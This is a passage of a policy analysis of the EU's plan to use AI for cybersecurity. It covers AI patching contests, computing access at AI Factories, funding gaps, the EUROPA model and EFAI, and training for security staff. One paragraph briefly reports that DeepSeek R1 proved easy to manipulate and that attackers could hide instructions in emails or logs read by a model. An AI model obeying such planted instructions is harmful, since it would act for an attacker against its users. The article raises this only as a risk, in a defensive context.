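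Seven teams reached the final. DARPA reported that their systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from American and South Korean universities and Samsung Research, won the first prize of $4 million, according to Axios. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the prize pool totaled $30.5 million, and the systems also found 27 confirmed flaws that nobody had planted, in projects such as curl.

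These results are good evidence that a competition can produce working repair systems. They are weaker evidence of what repairs cost in practice, because the $152 excludes the development of the systems and the time a maintainer needs to review a patch. A patch can also pass a contest's tests and still have the defects that Mierczuk and colleagues describe. The EU organisers could score entries by those researchers' strict definition of success and ask maintainers whether they would accept each patch.

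The American organisers also tried to get the systems into use. They released four of the seven as open source immediately and promised the other three within weeks, according to CyberScoop. They set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology working in critical infrastructure. Axios suggested that the free tools could help water utilities, rural hospitals and local governments, which often lack time and staff. These organisations would still need someone to run the tools and judge the results, so a service that does this for them would probably help more than the code alone.

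Work on the systems has continued since the final. OpenSSF, a part of the Linux Foundation that works on open source security, now hosts two projects from the competition, OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. The foundation has set up a group to develop such tools and help projects use them responsibly. FuzzingBrain alone has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to daily.dev. Again, this figure does not show how many of the flaws maintainers have fixed.

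If the EU competition also takes two years, it will produce winners in late 2028 at the earliest, long after maintainers have had to deal with the reports now waiting for them. European teams could save time by building on the open American systems and concentrating on repair. The Commission has yet to publish the rules that will determine whether they may do so and whether they may use American AI models.

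## European AI models, computing capacity, investment and skills

The third pillar of the Action Plan is meant to supply AI models and the computing capacity to run them, which European teams would need if the Commission kept American models out of the Grand Challenge. Under Key Action 8, the Commission and the Member States will aim to give defenders computing time at the EU's AI Factories. Key Action 9 is a set of training modules for security staff. The pillar also covers investment and includes the plan's most expensive goal, a European frontier model.

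### AI Factories and Gigafactories

An AI Factory is a centre where companies and researchers use one of the EU's public supercomputers to develop AI. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and European countries buy and run these supercomputers, lists health, manufacturing, climate and finance as typical fields in *AI Factories*. One of the supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful computers in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second European machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

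The Commission's 2025 plan, reproduced in European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, was for four AI gigafactories with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each, around four times as many as in the AI Factories then under construction. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU opened the bidding in July 2026 and raised the number of sites to seven. A security team that needs computing power in the coming months will have to seek it from the existing AI Factories.

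### What a defender could do with the computing power

Key Action 8 offers computing capacity to "test, train and deploy" AI models for cyber resilience. For example, a national response team might want to use a large open-weight model to search a power grid's control software for flaws. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A common data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the team would need at least 13 chips to load the model and more to run it at a useful speed. Few hospitals or regional authorities own such equipment. The team could use it at an AI Factory for a few weeks, and the code and the list of flaws could stay on a public European computer.

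Training would usually mean adapting an existing model, for instance with records of past intrusions at energy companies. Such records are scarce because victims tend to keep them secret. The European Commission therefore wants cyber-focused Factories to have "data labs", where users can work with sensitive industrial and security data under controlled and auditable conditions. The labs could be more useful to defenders than the Factories' chips, because a company can rent chips elsewhere but can't buy its competitors' incident records.

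Deployment is harder because supercomputers generally run jobs from a queue and for a fixed period, while a tool that monitors a hospital's network has to run day and night. A Factory is well suited to searches of program code that can wait a few days, but not to detecting intrusions unless it permanently sets aside part of the machine.

The Commission's wording covers "advanced and frontier AI models", but a Factory can run a closed model such as Mythos 5.2 only if the provider agrees to install it there. In practice, Key Action 8 therefore applies mostly to open-weight models.

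### Who can apply

EuroHPC already runs calls for computing time at the AI Factories. On 4 November it held a webinar on how it evaluates applications, with examples of successful projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026). The EU designed the Factories mainly for AI start-ups, small companies and researchers, a description that fits a European firm building a vulnerability scanner but not a water utility that only wants to use one. The utility would probably do better to hire such a firm. The Action Plan creates no separate route for security work and reserves no computing time for it.

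The Commission refers to "relevant cyber-focused AI Factories" without naming any. The specialities of Luxembourg's AI Factory include cybersecurity, finance and space, but no Factory seems to work on cybersecurity alone.

Competition for computing time could also increase. In June the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand Europe's data centres and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud services. The Act would give frontier AI projects priority, and training one large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Defenders with small jobs could therefore have to wait unless EuroHPC reserves some capacity for them. Parliament and the Council must approve the Act before it can apply.

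### Money committed and money hoped for

The Commission estimates that sovereign frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros. The sums in the plan or related to it are far smaller, and some are much more certain than others.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, for AI and cybersecurity | €200 million by the end of 2027 | Comes from existing budgets |
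| European Innovation Council Fund, for strategic defence technology | €100 million | Planned; cyber and AI companies get a part |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | Up to €5 billion | Investing since August, in many technologies |
| AI Gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion committed in July |
| European Tech Champions Initiative | More than €10 billion | About €2 billion from governments; the rest is a declared intention |
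| Proposed European equity capacity | No figure | Under consultation since June |

The €200 million is the firmest of these. It pays for research on AI as a security tool and on the security of AI. This includes three Horizon Europe projects, due to start at the end of 2026, on systems that detect attacks, respond to them and repair themselves. A current €96 million call under Digital Europe illustrates how such money is spent. CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call* lists €15 million for AI tools for public authorities, security teams and organisations covered by NIS2, and €20 million for AI security products for small and medium-sized companies. Applications close on 14 January 2027.

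The €100 million from the European Innovation Council Fund is for defence technology start-ups in general, so cyber and AI companies will receive only part of it. In November the Commission committed €100 million to the European Investment Bank (EIB) Group's Defence Equity Facility, which also invests in cybersecurity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). The facility is separate from the Innovation Council's fund, so this commitment does not show that the Commission has kept its promise about that fund.

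The Scaleup Europe Fund has met its deadline. The Swedish investment company EQT manages the fund, which will invest between €30 million and €300 million in each company (Zamfir, 2026, *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*). Its first investment, in August, went to ICEYE, a Finnish maker of radar satellites (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment*). The satellites are useful for European defence, but they do not protect hospital networks or help Europe develop a frontier AI model.

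The Gigafactories have the largest gap between announced and secured funding. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU was seeking €30 billion when bidding opened and had about €1 billion. Telecompaper puts the public share at over €10 billion, including matching funds from Member States, and the hoped-for private share at €20 billion.

The private part of such totals warrants caution. The European Commission (2025) was counting heavily on companies when it launched its InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion. Officials declined several requests from Communications of the ACM for interviews about how many contributors they had lined up. A spokesperson pointed to €150 billion pledged by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by the American investment firm General Catalyst. The group said only that investors "stand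 ready to activate" the money. The November pledges to the European Tech Champions Initiative are more precise, but 14 institutional investors have only declared that they intend to provide their €8 billion.

The proposed equity capacity matters most for frontier AI because it would buy large stakes in companies, encouraging private investors to invest too. It would also invest in clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence, so AI companies would compete with those sectors for funding.

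The funding falls far short of even €200 billion, the lowest reasonable reading of "hundreds of billions". The €200 million and the €100 million together come to 0.15% of that amount. If the whole Scaleup Europe Fund went to AI and all the money for the Gigafactories arrived, the total would still be about 18%. The comparison is rough because the Commission gives neither a breakdown of its estimate nor the period it covers.

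### The EUROPA model

The Commission's most concrete model project is EUROPA. In February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a European general-purpose model with more than 400 billion parameters. This competition is separate from the one on software repair. In June the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. The other members are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation.

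The EUROPA project's model should have about 500 billion parameters, handle all 24 official EU languages and come with an open source licence, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). The consortium may use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing power for up to a year and plans to release the model in 2027.

On 20 October Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, with four billion parameters. The company trained it on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. This shows that Domyn can train a model on European public supercomputers, but EUROPA will be 125 times as large. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, or about 3 × 10²³ in total for Domyn Edge. A model of EUROPA's size would need about 4 × 10²⁵ for the same amount of data, or fewer if it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models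 do.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. EUROPA could therefore fall under the same duties as the American models it is meant to replace. Anyone will be able to download EUROPA, so its developers could not withdraw it after release if it proved dangerous.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, expects a shortage of investment and difficulty persuading European companies to use European systems. The second is already a problem. According to Stanciuc, Politico reported in October that a large German technology firm had dropped the French developer Mistral in favour of Chinese open models.

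### A laboratory backed by seven countries

In the Action Plan, the Commission also promised to keep working with France and Germany on a European Frontier AI Initiative, which would pursue risky research, attract scientists and help them found companies. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris together with the Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Judging by its partners and purpose, EFAI is probably the same project with a new name and more members.

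EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

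The laboratory is to study new AI designs, such as models of the physical world, using 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half of the 25,000 in a typical AI Factory. That is substantial computing capacity for research, but little for training a model to compete with those of the largest American companies.

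The Commission also funds RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, which includes a network of frontier AI laboratories. RAISE receives €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*.

These projects have little time. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. Depending on the exact dates, five to 14 months of that period would remain when EFAI opened. A laboratory looking for entirely new designs is unlikely to deliver a usable model that quickly.

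### How far behind European models are

No frontier AI laboratory has its headquarters in the EU, according to The Record. Mistral is the best-known European developer, and in October it presented its trillion-parameter Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

According to AISI's July figures, China's GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind on cyber tasks compared with the leading models, which are American. If Mistral's Large 4 is as good at cyber tasks as it is in general, it probably trails the leading American models by at least as much as the Chinese models do. This estimate relies on Mistral's marketing, so a cyber test of Large 4 could easily change it.

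General rankings make the differences look smaller. The best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that CEPS cites. The leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, which is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, is more relevant, but success rates rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, even without Mythos, so it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

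The JRC's study of Chinese, American and European models could provide a better comparison if it included cyber tasks.

### Does Europe need its own frontier model?

Many defenders could manage with open-weight models, which are available now and cannot be switched off from abroad. According to the German Marshall Fund article, the best Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can do, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. CERT-EU built its system for finding vulnerabilities entirely with publicly available models. A model half a year behind the best is good enough for a hospital that still has hundreds of known flaws to patch.

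This approach depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, which Europe cannot make them do. If the releases stopped, copies already downloaded would still work, but they would quickly become outdated at the pace of progress that AISI has measured. CEPS also warns that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, and cites research by Palo Alto Networks in which DeepSeek R1 was highly susceptible to manipulation. This matters more when a model reads emails or system logs, where an attacker could hide instructions, than when a few trusted engineers use it privately.

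Others, including Aura Salla in Parliament in July, argue that Europe depends more on foreign infrastructure than on foreign models. An order from Washington could shut down a European model running in an American company's data centre, while a Chinese model on the European supercomputer JUPITER would keep running. On this view, funding computers and data centres protects Europe better than funding a single model.

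But European computers don't remove the dependence entirely. JUPITER uses chips from the American company Nvidia, and Stan points out that the Gigafactories will also rely on American chips. A US export ban could stop new deliveries and software updates. Chips already installed would still work, so Europe would have months or years to respond, time it did not have when the June order cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

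The Commission argues that having no frontier model may cost Europe even more than developing one, and that this cost will grow as Europe falls further behind. The argument is strongest for armed forces and intelligence services, which have the most to lose if a model has hidden behaviour or if their access is cut off during a conflict.

According to the German Marshall Fund article, France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. These changes are only a limited precedent for replacing American frontier models, because data analysis software is much cheaper to develop.

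The strongest objection to building frontier models in Europe is the cost. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train such models from 2027. EFAI's initial €1 billion would cover one budget of that size, but if it has to last five years, the laboratory will have about €200 million a year. The think tank favours a public-private non-profit that can take risks on new research, which is close to EFAI's current form. A breakthrough could let Europe catch up using far less computing power, but governments cannot rely on one when planning their defences.

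The evidence suggests that hospitals, utilities and most public authorities would do better to run open-weight models on European computers than to wait for a European frontier model. Governments have a stronger reason to pay for a European model when it is for military and intelligence work, even if it is somewhat weaker than the best American one. More computing capacity would help in both cases, because the same chips can run a Chinese open-weight model this year and train a European model later.

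### Training people to use the tools

The training modules under Key Action 9 are for cybersecurity workers who need to learn how to use AI tools. The Commission will develop them with Member States and industry through the Cybersecurity Skills Academy, and wants to explore links with a planned AI Skills Academy. It has not set out what the modules will teach. Judging by the problems that maintainers and operators report, the most useful subjects would be how to check an AI finding, how to test an AI-written patch and how to limit what an AI agent may do on a network.

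ENISA is to revise the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which describes typical jobs in the field, such as incident responder and penetration tester, and the knowledge each one requires. Employers can use it to write job advertisements, and training providers can use it to plan courses. ENISA will add AI skills to the existing profiles and define new jobs where necessary. Ideally the revision would come before the training modules, so that the modules could teach what the new profiles require, but it has no date and the modules are due in the last quarter of 2026.

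Neither measure will do much about the shortage of staff. When the Commission set up the Academy in 2023, it estimated that the EU had been short of between 260,000 and 500,000 cybersecurity professionals in 2022. That estimate is uncertain and predates the current AI tools. Courses for existing staff can save time, but they add no new people. If 100,000 professionals took the modules and each saved 10% of their working hours, the gain would equal 10,000 full-time staff, or less than 4% of the lower estimate.

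AI could also make the shortage worse, as the Commission acknowledges. People have to check the flaws that AI reports. Many beginners also learn the job by sorting routine alerts, so if organisations hand that task to AI, they will need another way to train the experts who supervise it.

Some money for training is available outside the plan. The current Digital Europe call includes €11 million for national centres that support the cybersecurity community and €15 million for testing how well organisations in highly critical sectors are prepared. The €15 million can cover exercises and courses.

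It is unclear how far work on the modules or the revised framework had progressed by early December. An early outline of the modules would be useful because universities and private training companies could start teaching from it before the Commission finished its own courses.
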